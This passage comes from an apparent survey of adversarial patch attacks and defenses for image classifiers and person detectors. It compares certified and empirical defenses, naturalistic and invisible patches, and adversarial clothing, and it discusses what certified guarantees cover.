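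Raising the number of patches a defense assumes does not help either. A two-patch defense treats every input as if it might have two patches, so its certificate for such an input has to allow for two more, or four in total. A four-patch defense would then need to allow for eight. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no defense that applies the same number of masks to every input can certify a successfully patched image.

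### How MRCert separates the cases

MRCert, their own defense, adjusts the number of masks to what the image appears to contain:

1. Apply every pair of masks. If the label always matches that of the unmasked image, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added. If there is one, treat the image as having one patch and return that label.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks whose combined label stays the same when any two more are added, and return that label. This is for images that appear to have two patches.
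4. If all of this fails, return the label of the unmasked image.

PatchCleanser adds one mask in its second round, while MRCert adds two in step 2 because there might be a second patch. If the first mask misses both patches, one more mask can hide only one of them, and the other might keep the label wrong wherever that mask is placed. With two more masks, some pair hides both patches, and the correct label reappears.

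Certification uses one more mask than the step that produced the label. If the image stopped at step 1, its label must stay the same under every set of three masks. If it stopped at step 2, at least one mask must give a label that stays the same under any three additional masks, for a total of four. MRCert doesn't certify images that reach step 3 or 4.

To see why the second certificate is valid, suppose the surviving mask A gives the label "dog". If an attacker changes any one permitted region of the received image, some mask B hides that region. The new image and the received image are identical once A and B are applied to both, so the new image's label under these masks is also "dog", and it stays "dog" when any two further masks are added.

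MRCert must also return "dog" for the new image. In step 1, A and B are one of the pairs, so the labels can agree only on "dog". In steps 2 and 3, A and B are among the pairs of masks added to whatever is already in place, and adding them gives "dog", which rules out any other label. The procedure can't reach step 4 because A and B pass the test in step 3. The clean original is one of the images the attacker could produce, so it gets the same label as the received image.

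The certificate assumes that the received image has at most one patch. But if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every set of four masks, even three patches can't produce a certified wrong label, because both forms of certificate test every set of three masks, and one of those sets hides all three patches. With 16-pixel patches, 38.7% of ImageNet images pass this four-mask check. For the others, a second patch might be enough to produce a certified wrong label.

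### MRCert under attack

Zhou and colleagues tested the certificates on 500 attacked images from each dataset. The attack used 80 random starts with 150 steps each. It had full access to the underlying classifier but did not account for the masking procedure. The table gives the ImageNet results.

| | MRCert, 16 pixels | PatchCURE, 16 pixels | MRCert, 32 pixels | PatchCURE, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
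| Correct label returned | 62.4% | 67.6% | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| Correct and certified | 44.2% | 12.8% | 24.8% | 0% |
| Correct and certified, among images that fooled the classifier | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% | 0% |

The reported 35.1% covers only the images on which the attack succeeded. With a 16-pixel patch, the undefended classifier still labeled 14.6% of the 500 attacked images correctly. It mislabeled the other 427, and MRCert returned a certified correct label for about 150 of those. With a 32-pixel patch, the attack fooled the classifier on all 500.

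Leaving out the failed attacks makes it hard to compare patch sizes. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 pixels, the figure rises from 41.5% to 46.6% when the patch grows from 16 to 32 pixels. The rise comes from counting a different set of images, not from certification becoming easier. The smaller patch fooled the classifier on only about a third of the images, presumably those classified with the least confidence, while the larger one fooled it on nearly all.

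The certificates reduce accuracy on attacked images. With 32-pixel patches, it is 13 percentage points lower for MRCert than for PatchCURE, which uses the same classifier but gives users no way to know which of its answers on these images to trust. The two defenses are almost equally accurate on clean images. MRCert can certify ImageNet's validation images in 34 hours on one graphics processor, even with sets of four masks, because it produces the masked copies inside the network, as PatchCURE does.

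Voting defenses can also certify images that already have a patch, if the lead in votes is large enough. VOT guarantees that every patched version will be certified for 30.5% of ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches and 12.1% with 32-pixel patches. MRCert guarantees this for 38.7% and 15.6%. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, VOT guarantees it for 28.6% of images and MRCert for 28.2%.

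## Size, shape and number in defenses without proofs

Unlike a certified defense, an empirical defense doesn't need a stated patch budget. It usually still depends on the size, shape and number of patches, through some setting that looks like an engineering detail.

Many empirical defenses try to find the patch and remove it before the model processes the image. Some use a neural network to find it, and that network is trained on patches of some particular size and shape. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews IDBD and Jedi, which instead slide a small window across the image and look for unusually unpredictable pixel values. The width of the window affects what they can find, since a large patch whose colors change slowly could look ordinary in every window. *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) describes an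 earlier method that hides the k% of pixels with the most influence on the label and checks whether the label changes. The method can't completely hide a patch that covers more than k% of the image, even though patch size isn't one of its settings.

### Completing the patch to a square

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) protects object detectors by blacking out whatever looks like a patch. A neural network called the segmenter first marks suspicious pixels. It was trained on 55,000 attacked images per dataset, with patches 100 pixels wide, and then on patches optimized to fool it.

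An attacker who knows about the segmenter can still make it miss part of a patch, so a second step completes the marked area into a full square. The defender supplies a list of possible patch widths. For squares of each listed width at every position, the completion step counts the pixels where the square and the marked area disagree and divides by the square's area. If the result is at most a tolerance γ, the square is a candidate. The defense blacks out all the candidates. If the real patch is a square of a listed width and the segmenter's error is within the tolerance, the patch is a candidate, so the blacked-out area always includes all of it.

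Suppose γ is 20% and the segmenter marks only 80 of the 100 columns in a patch. The missing columns could be on either side of the marked strip, so squares extending in either direction qualify, and together they black out an area 120 pixels wide. In practice, the defense starts with a low γ and raises it until some square qualifies. If it reaches a preset maximum without finding one, it classifies the image as having no patch.

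The listed widths are 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 25, 50, 75 and 100 pixels for xView, a set of overhead images. The main tests used 75, 100 and 125 pixels on COCO and 50, 75 and 100 pixels on xView, all of which are on the lists.

A patch width between two listed ones may not matter much, because a somewhat larger square can qualify at a higher tolerance. A patch much wider than the largest listed width is a bigger problem. Even if the segmenter correctly marks every pixel of a 177-pixel square, the marked area differs from any 125-pixel square by more than that square's own area, so no tolerance below 100% would produce a candidate. The same is true of a strip 25 pixels high and 400 long, which has the same area as the 100-pixel patch, and of two 100-pixel patches far apart. The formula compares everything the segmenter marks with one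 square, so when the step considers one of the two patches, it counts the other as an error.

Liu and colleagues put one square patch in each image in their main experiments. They also tested rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses with the same number of pixels as the squares. These attacks were adaptive, and the segmenter had been trained only on squares. For this test, the defense blacked out the pixels the segmenter marked as well as the completed squares, and they report strong robustness for all five shapes.

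This method handles compact shapes fairly easily. A circle with the same area as a 100-pixel square is 113 pixels across. When the two share a center, the regions covered by just one of them total only 18% of the square's area, and the segmenter's marks can cover the parts of the circle that stick out. With the long strip, the completion step contributes nothing, so the defense depends on the segmenter alone.

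A test of the separate components gives some idea of how much that would reduce performance. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. All the scores are from adaptive attacks with 100-pixel square patches.

| | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter after its first training | 18.7 | 11.1 |
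| Segmenter also trained on attacks against itself | 40.5 | 15.4 |
| With the completion step | 44.0 | 22.1 |

On COCO, most of the protection comes from the segmenter's second round of training, and removing the completion step lowers the score by 3.5 points. On xView, removing it lowers the score by 6.7 points, which is 40% of the total gain. The drop could be larger for a strip-shaped patch, because the segmenter wasn't trained on any.

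Completion can also remove too much. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang et al., 2024) applied Segment and Complete to face recognition with patches covering 8% of the image. It compared a segmenter trained on random-noise patches with one trained on optimized patches, which found patches better. Against one of the strongest attacks, the better segmenter reduced successful impersonations from 64.6% to 22.1%, but attempts only to prevent recognition succeeded more often, 85.8% of the time instead of 78.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute this increase to the better segmenter being more likely to mask the eyes and nose.

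### A box around the most influential pixels

Jujutsu defends image classifiers against a patch that forces the same wrong label on almost any picture. It works in three steps:

1. Compute how much each pixel influenced the label, smooth the resulting map and draw a box around its highest point.
2. Copy the contents of the box into two unrelated pictures, in a spot that matters little to their labels. If both pictures now get the label of the original image, treat the image as attacked.
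3. Replace the contents of the box with whatever an image generator produces from the surroundings, and classify the image again. If the label changes, return the new one. If it stays the same, treat the detection as a false alarm and keep the old label.

The main tests used square patches covering 5% to 7% of the image and a square box covering about 20%. On a 224×224-pixel image, the largest patch is about 59 pixels wide and the box is 102. The defender has to choose the size of the box, and Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman used ImageNet to measure the effect of that choice. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of successfully attacked images for which the defense restores the correct label.

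| Box width | Attacks detected | Robust accuracy | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 pixels | 91.9% | 81.9% | 0.1% |
| 90 pixels | 94.9% | 80.9% | 0.7% |
| 102 pixels | 97.7% | 78.7% | 1.7% |
| 114 pixels | 98.9% | 70.4% | 4.3% |
| 122 pixels | 99.1% | 63.1% | 7.8% |

This is much the same trade-off as with PatchCleanser's masks. A larger box is more likely to contain the whole patch, but the generator then has to fill in more of the picture. The 102-pixel box also worked in further tests with patches that covered 8% to 10% of the image and were at most 71 pixels wide. For a printed patch next to a phone, the researchers enlarged the box to 142 pixels, covering 40% of the image, because the patch took up more of the picture. A defender who doesn't know how close the camera will be can't make that adjustment in advance.

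Rectangular patches required another change. The test patch measured 36 by 96 pixels, so it just fits inside the 102-pixel box, which is centered on the peak of the influence map. If the peak is more than three pixels off-center along the patch's length, one end of the patch sticks out. The researchers therefore assumed that the defender knows the patch's shape, and used a box of about the same area with sides in the ratio 6 to 4. With this box, Jujutsu detected 97.3% of the attacks on average over four datasets, and its robust accuracy was 78.3%. They report results for rectangular patches only with this box, so it isn't clear how much knowing the shape helped.

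They suggest using several boxes of different shapes and raising an alarm if any of them contains something suspicious. This is similar to PatchCleanser's six rectangles and has a similar drawback, since every extra box adds another chance of a false alarm.

For several patches, the researchers repeated the whole procedure until the box no longer contained anything suspicious. Detection stayed above 96% for two and three patches, but robust accuracy fell from 77.5% with one patch to 73.1% with two and 47.0% with three. Three boxes that don't overlap cover 62% of the image, so the generator has little of the original to work from.

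The adaptive attacks used 7% patches in the standard setting and were not tested with other shapes or with several patches. One attack optimized the patch to have little influence in the map, so that the box would land somewhere else. It succeeded about 5% of the time, compared with 99% for an ordinary patch on an undefended model, because a patch with little influence on the label is also less likely to change it.

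This is good evidence for patches that fit inside the box, but an attacker whose patch doesn't fit has no need to hide its influence. If the part outside the box still forces the wrong label after step 3, Jujutsu treats the detection as a false alarm and returns the attacker's label. Another adaptive attack suggests that this could work. When the defense replaced a random half of the pixels in the box, patches optimized for this succeeded on 28% to about 60% of the images, depending on the dataset, but almost none succeeded when it replaced three quarters.

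A square patch would have to cover about 41% of the image to leave half of its area outside a 102-pixel box. A strip 16 pixels high across the whole image covers only 7%, the same share as the tested squares, but 54% of the strip lies outside the box. It would take an experiment to show whether half a strip works as well as a random half of a square.

### Feature Norm Clipping and a growing patch

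Feature Norm Clipping caps the norm, or length, of the feature vector that a detector computes for each small area of the image. This norm tends to be unusually large where there is an adversarial patch. The defense applies the cap everywhere, without trying to find the patch, and uses no box or list of sizes. Zhang and colleagues chose it for a size test because it seemed to be independent of patch size.

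The researchers put a square patch on every person in a set of pedestrian photographs and ran Faster R-CNN, a common detector, on the results. Each patch's width was a fixed fraction, normally 0.2, of the diagonal of the box around the person. For a person 100 pixels wide and 240 high, the diagonal is 260 pixels, so the patch is 52 pixels wide and covers 11% of the box. The researchers increased the width in steps to 1.5 times this value, or 78 pixels and 25% of the box in this example. The attacker always optimized a 300-by-300 image, which the researchers scaled to the patch size, so the number of optimized values stayed the same.

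With patches of the normal size, the detector's average precision for people was 37.3% without the defense and above 53% with it, even against adaptive patches, which are optimized against the defended detector. As the patches grew, the defended detector stayed above 60% against patches made for the undefended one, but its score dropped quickly against adaptive patches. At 1.5 times the normal width (2.25 times the area), the defended detector's score against adaptive patches was not significantly different from the undefended detector's score against patches made for it.

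In this experiment, the attacker needed both larger patches and knowledge of the defense. Larger non-adaptive patches failed, so the larger adaptive ones didn't succeed just by hiding more of each person. Knowing the defense wasn't enough at the normal patch size, since the defended detector still did much better than the undefended one.

A plausible explanation is that the cap limits how much each small area can contribute to the detector's decision. A patch made for the undefended detector relies on a few very large values, which the cap removes at any patch size. An adaptive patch relies on many values below the cap, and a patch with 2.25 times the area has about 2.25 times as many of them. PatchGuard's proof bounds a similar quantity, the number of features the patch can reach. Feature Norm Clipping therefore seems to work only up to some patch size, although none of its settings specifies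 that size.

This was one defense, tested on one detector with one method of making patches, so other defenses may behave differently. But the result shows that a size test with non-adaptive patches can make a defense look independent of size when it isn't. Segment and Complete was tested against adaptive patches at several sizes. On COCO, its score fell only from 43.6 to 39.2 as the patch grew from 75 to 125 pixels wide, 2.8 times the area, although all of those widths were on its list. Zhang and colleagues went on to test nine defenses against adversarial clothing, which the next section covers.

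### Defenses for patches of unknown size and shape

Some defenses are claimed to work without any knowledge of what the patch looks like. Unlike IBCD, they don't try to measure the patch first.

Embodied Active Defense uses a camera that can move. It views an object, chooses the next viewpoint and combines the views, on the theory that a patch that fools the model from one angle will be less effective from others. Wu and colleagues trained it on patches filled with random noise so that it wouldn't depend on any particular attack.

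For the shape test, they trained the defense on rectangular patches and then attacked it with rectangles, ellipses and diamonds of equal area, about 4% of the image in the published examples. The task was to detect cars in computer-generated images. The table gives mean average precision, averaged over three attack methods.

| Patch | Undefended detector | With the defense | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
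| None | 63.4 | 75.9 | 12.5 |
| Rectangle | 49.5 | 63.6 | 14.1 |
| Ellipse | 56.4 | 70.3 | 13.9 |
| Diamond | 59.2 | 71.7 | 12.5 |

Both the defended and undefended detectors scored higher against the unfamiliar shapes than against the rectangle used in training, so the ellipses and diamonds were weaker attacks. Wu and colleagues take the higher defended scores as evidence of exceptional generalizability. Most of the defense's advantage over the undefended detector is present without any patch, presumably because several views help on clean images too, and for diamonds the advantage is no larger than on clean images. The test shows that the new shapes didn't break the defense, but it gives little evidence of how much protection the defense adds against them.

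The attackers in this test had access to the model, but Wu and colleagues report no adaptive attack for it. They did run adaptive attacks on the face-recognition version, with patches covering 8% of the image. The best of these prevented recognition in 22.1% of cases, compared with 13.7% for the best standard attack. In a separate test using only standard attacks, the best attack's success rate rose from 13.7% to 16.8% and then 34.8% as the patch grew from 8% to 10% and 12% of the image. The defense had been trained on 10% patches. Each figure is based on about 100 pairs of faces, so the exact values are uncertain, but the jump at 12% is large enough to make an adaptive test at that size worthwhile. Given the result for Feature Norm Clipping, it's hard to be confident that the defense would withstand a larger patch made by an attacker who knows how it works.

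*Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) detects patches by comparing an image with a database of known ones. The method divides the image into a grid and uses a pretrained network to turn each cell into a list of numbers that summarizes its content. If a cell is similar enough to a stored example, the system passes the closest matches and the new image to a vision-language model, a model that can answer questions about pictures, which classifies the image as containing an adversarial patch or not. The best model tested was right 98% of the time, and the best one with openly available weights was right 95% of the time.

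Kazoom and colleagues say that their method doesn't rely on geometric assumptions and can handle irregular and natural-looking patches. It avoids a fixed outline, and adding an example to the database is much easier than retraining a segmenter. But the database and the grid still introduce some geometric assumptions. The stored patches come from three existing sources and are placed at random positions and scales, and a new patch has to resemble one of them for the search to help. Cell size also matters, because a small patch in a large cell contributes only part of that cell's summary.

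The tests used patches between 25 and 65 pixels wide. The largest would cover 8.4% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The two attack methods were the original adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues, which is also one of the database's sources, and Patch-Fool, which targets a newer type of classifier. Both are designed to fool the classifier, and neither tries to evade the detection system. An attacker who knew the database could optimize a patch to fool the classifier while staying below the similarity threshold in every cell, and the tests don't measure how often that would succeed.

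*Concept-Based Masking* suppresses the internal concepts that influence the classifier most, so a defender can run it without supplying a patch size. The paper tests its claim the most narrowly, using only three conventional square patches, up to 39 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. These results don't show whether the method would work against a patch covering 10% of the image or a strip running across it.

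## Natural-looking patches and patterned clothing

An attacker can also depart from those tests by changing how the patch looks or how much of the image it covers. A certificate for a 32-pixel square holds for any pattern inside the square, including a picture of a dog, but it doesn't cover a patterned shirt that fills half the image.

Many empirical defenses rely on patches having a particular appearance. Local Gradient Smoothing dampens sharp changes, while Jedi and IDBD search for unpredictable pixel values. A smooth, ordinary-looking patch can get past these defenses without being any larger than a noisy one.

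### Searching the outputs of an image generator

Most patch attacks adjust every pixel freely, which tends to produce garish patterns that people notice. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, search instead among the pictures that an image generator can produce. One of their generators, BigGAN, turns a list of 120 numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture of a chosen class, such as a dog. The attacker adjusts the latent vector and leaves the pixels to the generator:

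1. Draw a random latent vector and generate a picture from it.
2. Paste the picture onto the clothing of the people in a batch of photographs and run the detector.
3. For each box the detector reports, multiply the probability that it contains an object by the probability that the object is a person. Take the highest product in each photograph and average these over the batch.
4. Change the latent vector in the direction that lowers this average, with a small penalty for abrupt changes between neighboring pixels.
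5. Clip every number in the vector to the range from −τ to τ, and repeat.

Clipping keeps the vector close to zero because the generator was trained on vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution and tends to produce unrealistic pictures from vectors far from zero. A smaller τ keeps the picture more natural but weakens the attack. The default of 50 is a loose limit, since a number drawn from a standard normal distribution rarely exceeds 3.

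The table gives mean average precision for two detectors on pedestrian photographs. The researchers treated each detector's own output on the clean photographs as correct, so the score without a patch is 100.

| Patch | YOLOv4-tiny | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 75.7 | 73.0 |
| Plain gray | 64.7 | 61.5 |
| Dog, made for YOLOv4-tiny | 8.7 | 60.0 |
| Dog, made for Faster R-CNN | 29.1 | 42.5 |
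| Unrestricted pattern, made for a YOLO model | 3.3 | 39.4 |

The unrestricted pattern is the strongest attack on both detectors, as expected, since natural pictures are only a small part of what an attacker could print. The dog patch made for YOLOv4-tiny works very well there, but on Faster R-CNN it is barely better than a plain gray patch.

In return, the generated patches look less suspicious. In a survey of 24 people, 67% and 75% called two of them natural, compared with 8% and 50% for two patches from earlier attacks. They still looked less natural than real photographs. In a second survey, 100% of participants called a real picture of a dog natural, compared with 63% for a generated one.

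Attackers can make up for the lost strength with a bigger patch. When Hu and colleagues raised the patch scale from 0.1 to 0.2, the detector's average precision fell from 74.6% to 17.3%, and at 0.3 it was 1.6%. In the physical test, they printed the dog on a T-shirt at 40 by 30 centimeters. At about two meters from the camera, YOLOv4-tiny detected the wearer in 24% to 44% of cases, depending on the setting, but always detected a person in an ordinary shirt. If the wearer fills a box 180 centimeters high and 60 wide, the print covers 11% of it. A natural-looking patch can therefore be larger than a certificate allows for.

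A later attack, in *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023), also searches a generator's outputs but doesn't use the detector's gradients, so the attacker doesn't need the detector's internal parameters.

### NAPGuard

*NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense designed to find natural-looking patches. It uses an ordinary object detector, YOLOv5, retrained to recognize a single class called "patch".

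NAPGuard's design assumes that the harmful part of a patch is mostly in its fine detail. In a noisy patch, this detail stands out from the background, so a detector can learn to use the contrast. In a natural-looking patch, the fine detail resembles the surroundings, which removes most of that contrast. NAPGuard is therefore also trained on a sharpened copy of each image, in which the background has more fine detail too. Training penalizes differences between the network's internal features for the original and the sharpened copy, and also requires the network to find the patch in the sharpened copy. In use, the defense slightly blurs some regions of the image to suppress natural features before detecting patches.

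The researchers built a dataset of 9,266 images with 25 patches from earlier papers, 15 of them natural-looking. Some came from image generators, and three came from Legitimate Adversarial Patches, a method whose results look like cartoons, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). The table shows average precision at locating the patches. The researchers pasted AdvTexture, a pattern designed for clothing, onto people as a flat patch.

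| Method | Natural-looking patches | AdvTexture as a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Ad-YOLO, an earlier patch detector | 30.8% | 77.0% |
| YOLOv5 with ordinary training | 52.9% | 69.5% |
| NAPGuard | 91.0% | 94.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training comes from the sharpened copies. Adding the blur raises the figure for natural-looking patches only from 90.9% to 91.0%. The comparison with ordinary YOLOv5 is fair, but the one with Segment and Complete is unfair to that defense because the researchers trained it with its original settings instead of on their dataset.

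Eighteen of the 25 patches appeared only in the test images, so the result isn't just memorization. But the attackers who made these patches weren't trying to evade NAPGuard, and the researchers pasted them into the images digitally. According to the supplement to *NAPGuard* (2024), every patch had a scale of either 0.15 or 0.2.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports an independent test of NAPGuard and concludes that it performs poorly on small objects. NAPGuard's average precision was 99.5% on the INRIA pedestrian photographs, which were part of its training data, but between 43% and 58% on four other datasets. It often drew a box that was too small or missed the patch altogether.

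### A patch that people can't see

A naturalistic patch is still a visible picture. Dutta and Zhang (2025) try to hide the patch completely with *IAP* (Invisible Adversarial Patch), which changes an image's existing pixels as inconspicuously as possible.

It begins by choosing a position. People notice changes less in busy textures than in smooth areas, so the attack scores each possible position by

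G = sum over the patch's pixels of J / S,

where J measures how much a pixel's location matters to the correct label and S measures how easily a person would notice a change there. S is high where neighboring pixels are similar. The best position is therefore both important to the classifier and visually busy. The attack then adjusts the pixels until the classifier gives the wrong label with 90% confidence. It tries to keep each pixel's base color and penalizes visible changes, but it sets no fixed limit on how much a pixel may change.

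In the main tests, the patch was 84 pixels wide and covered 14% of the image, and the attacker had to make the classifier label the image "toaster". This worked on 99.4% of ImageNet pictures with one undefended network. Shrinking the patch to 2% of the image reduced the success rate to 72.2%. In a study with 28 participants, most of whom knew about adversarial examples, they picked out the attacked image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a simpler attack that limits how far each pixel can change.

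Dutta and Zhang tested the attack against six defenses. DIFFender and DiffPAD, the two not yet mentioned, use image-generating models to find and repair the patch. The table gives the share of images that the classifier still labeled "toaster" after each defense, and includes Brown and colleagues' original method for comparison.

| Defense | Conspicuous patch | Invisible patch |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 78.6% |
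| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Segment and Complete | 2.7% | 100% |
| Digital Watermarking | 1.4% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 98.6% |

The attack was optimized against the undefended classifier, so an adaptive version could do even better. Jujutsu's box may miss the patch because the most influential part of the picture is somewhere else, but that can't explain all of its failures. On the network used in these tests, the point of highest attention, by a measure similar to Jujutsu's, was outside the patch in only 54% of the attacked images. Jujutsu also relies on a patch forcing the same label when it is copied into other pictures, and a patch made for one particular image may not do that.

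None of the six defenses is certified. A certificate for a 32-pixel square would cover the 2% version of this patch but not the 84-pixel version used in the main tests.

The invisible version is mainly a digital attack because it starts from the exact pixels of one image. For a physical test, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker and printed the result. The printed patch fooled the classifier on 70% of a small set of photographs.

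### Patterns that cover the whole body

Adversarial textures are patterns that cover most of an object's surface, so a defense has no small patch to find or mask. AdvTexture clothes are sewn from cloth printed with many copies of a patch that join without visible edges, so a camera sees part of the pattern from any side.

A later method, AdvCaT, optimizes the pattern on a 3D model of a dressed person and makes it resemble camouflage. Zhang and colleagues use the same rendering process in their clothing experiment. They don't test whether the clothes look natural, so they drop the camouflage requirement, and their results are about coverage.

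The process renders the 3D figure from different angles, places it in front of a background photograph and runs the detector. It then changes the texture to make the detector less confident that there is a person. Random distortions imitate lighting, camera noise and the stretching of cloth. Because a pattern may sit slightly lower on one wearer than on another, Zhang and colleagues optimized a texture 10% larger than needed in each direction and used a random crop of it at each step. They then printed the texture on cloth and had it made into a shirt and trousers.

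### Nine defenses against one outfit

The experiment covers nine defenses. Six have come up already: Local Gradient Smoothing, IDBD, Jedi, Segment and Complete, NAPGuard and Feature Norm Clipping. The other three are adversarial patch-feature energy (APE), which limits unusual internal features where it suspects a patch; a universal defensive frame (UDF), which adds a trained frame to the image; and adversarial training. The adversarially trained detector learned from images with tiny changes to every pixel and no patches.

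Zhang and colleagues first tested the textures digitally on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS. With a random texture, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 88.5% for people. An adversarial texture reduced it to 0.03%. Adversarial training and Feature Norm Clipping resisted the texture made for the undefended detector, so the researchers used adaptive attacks against those two defenses, but not against the other seven. No defense kept either detector's average precision above 7%.

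For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues made four outfits and tested them only against Faster R-CNN. Two people between 178 and 188 centimeters tall wore the outfits and turned in circles in front of a camera. The researchers counted a frame as a success for the attacker if the detector drew no box that had confidence above 0.5 and overlapped the person enough. Each column of the table is an outfit, labeled by the detector it was optimized against. The last outfit was optimized against all three detectors at once.

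| Defense in use | Undefended | Adversarial training | Feature Norm Clipping | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
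| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Feature Norm Clipping | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |

The outfits made for a single detector transfer unevenly. The one made for the undefended detector succeeded in only 5.47% of frames against adversarial training and about a quarter against IDBD and Local Gradient Smoothing. A defender who tested only that outfit might conclude that these three defenses work. The outfit made for all three detectors succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against every defense, including seven that were not used to design it.

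The rates for NAPGuard and for Segment and Complete are identical to those for the undefended detector with all four outfits, so these defenses probably did nothing to counter the attacks. This is surprising for NAPGuard, which located AdvTexture with 94.2% average precision when it was a flat patch on a person. But NAPGuard had learned to find a bounded patch against its surroundings, and the pattern covered nearly all of these people's clothing. Coverage may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two experiments also used different patterns.

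At 4 meters, most defenses worked best when the person stood side-on, probably because the camera sees less of the pattern from that angle. When the person faced the camera, the combined outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defense.

When the wearer faced toward or away from the camera, the attack became much less successful against Local Gradient Smoothing and UDF beyond about 6 meters. Averaged over all angles, success rates fell with distance for every defense except Jedi and adversarial training, but they stayed above 20% throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adversarially trained detector did worse at long range because it is bad at detecting small objects. The physical results don't include the same people in ordinary clothes, so it isn't clear how many of those misses the pattern caused.

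The experiment is small. All the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per outfit. The frames show two people turning around, so neighboring frames are not independent tests, and differences of a few points between defenses mean little. A success rate of 65% or more against all nine defenses is too high to attribute to the small sample, although shorter or heavier wearers might get different results.

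None of the nine defenses was certified, so the experiment didn't contradict any proof. It also didn't vary the area of the pattern while holding everything else constant. The closest evidence on the effect of area is the researchers' own test of Feature Norm Clipping with increasingly large square patches.

### Whether a garment is a patch

Some definitions would exclude clothing. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes physical patches as small and typically printed as posters or stickers. A practical argument for this narrow definition is that if every garment counts as a patch, a defense can fail a "patch" test while doing everything it was built to do. Segment and Complete, for example, looks for squares of listed widths, and its designers never claimed that it would detect trousers.

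Patterned clothing arguably fits the formal definition of a patch, because the attacker chooses what goes in the region of pixels that shows the shirt and trousers, and the definition doesn't require that region to be small or compact. There is also no obvious line between a printed square on a T-shirt, a print that covers the whole front and a pattern that covers the whole shirt. Researchers already mix the categories. The NAPGuard dataset labels AdvTexture as a patch, and Zhang and colleagues point out that its optimization is still based on patches, even though the finished product is clothing.

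The formal definition seems more useful because it counts a garment as a patch outside the usual budget. The designers' narrower claims still hold under this definition, but anyone who wants to protect a person detector can see that those claims don't cover what a person might wear.

A certificate that covered clothing would have to guarantee that the detector finds a person from the head, hands, shoes and background alone. This is possible in principle, unlike a guarantee for the 30 sign, which an attacker can turn into a genuine-looking 80. A person in a strange outfit still has a visible face or back of the head, and people easily recognize that someone is there.

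## What a guarantee is worth when the attacker exceeds the limit

A defender who installs a certified defense today gets a proof about small patches, and the attacker may turn up in a patterned shirt. For a certified image x with correct label y, the proof establishes one conditional statement about the defended model D:

if x′ is in A(x), then D(x′) = y.

A certificate covers only patches within its budget, so it remains true however the defense responds to an attack outside that budget. If a defense is certified for 32-pixel squares, testing it with a 33-pixel patch neither refutes nor supports the certificate, whether or not the patch fools the defense. Only a successful attack within the budget on a certified image would reveal an error in the proof or the software.

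*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* says that certified defenses provide "guaranteed robustness against all possible attacks for the given threat model". The guarantee covers only attacks within that threat model, and no one has proved the much stronger claim of robustness against all possible attacks.

### A mix of attackers

Take PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet, and suppose that 70% of attacks use a patch within the budget. If an attack's chance of being within the budget doesn't depend on the image it targets, then

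0.621 × 0.70 = 0.435,

and the guaranteed accuracy over all attacks is 43.5%. The model may get some of the other 56.5% right, but there is no proof that it will.

The independence assumption matters a lot. Suppose attackers target every test image once, and those who stay within the budget start with the uncertified images. They can identify these images because the usual threat model assumes they have the classifier. Uncertified images then account for 37.9 of the 70 percentage points of attacks within the budget, so the guarantee holds for 32.1% of images. If the attackers who exceed the budget target uncertified images instead, the figure is 62.1%.

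The 70% also needs a justification. The usual threat model assumes that the attacker knows the whole defense, including the assumed patch size. If such an attacker can freely exceed the limit, no attack has to stay within it, and the guaranteed accuracy is zero. A figure above zero therefore depends on something outside the threat model, such as a guard, a lack of space or an attacker who doesn't know the limit.

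A defender who knows something about attackers can use that knowledge to choose the limit. The next table uses PatchCleanser's certified accuracies and an invented mix of patch sizes, again assuming that patch size is independent of the image.

| Assumed patch width | Attacks within the limit | Certified accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy over all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 70% | 62.1% | 43.5% |
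| 64 pixels | 95% | 46.1% | 43.8% |
| 112 pixels | 100% | 20.5% | 20.5% |

The 64-pixel setting has a much lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it does slightly better against this mix. It outperforms the standard setting whenever fewer than about three quarters of the attacks that fit within 64 pixels also fit within 32. Nobody seems to have measured the patch sizes that real attackers use, so a defender can't yet fill in the second column with real data.

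### A scattered patch against PatchCleanser

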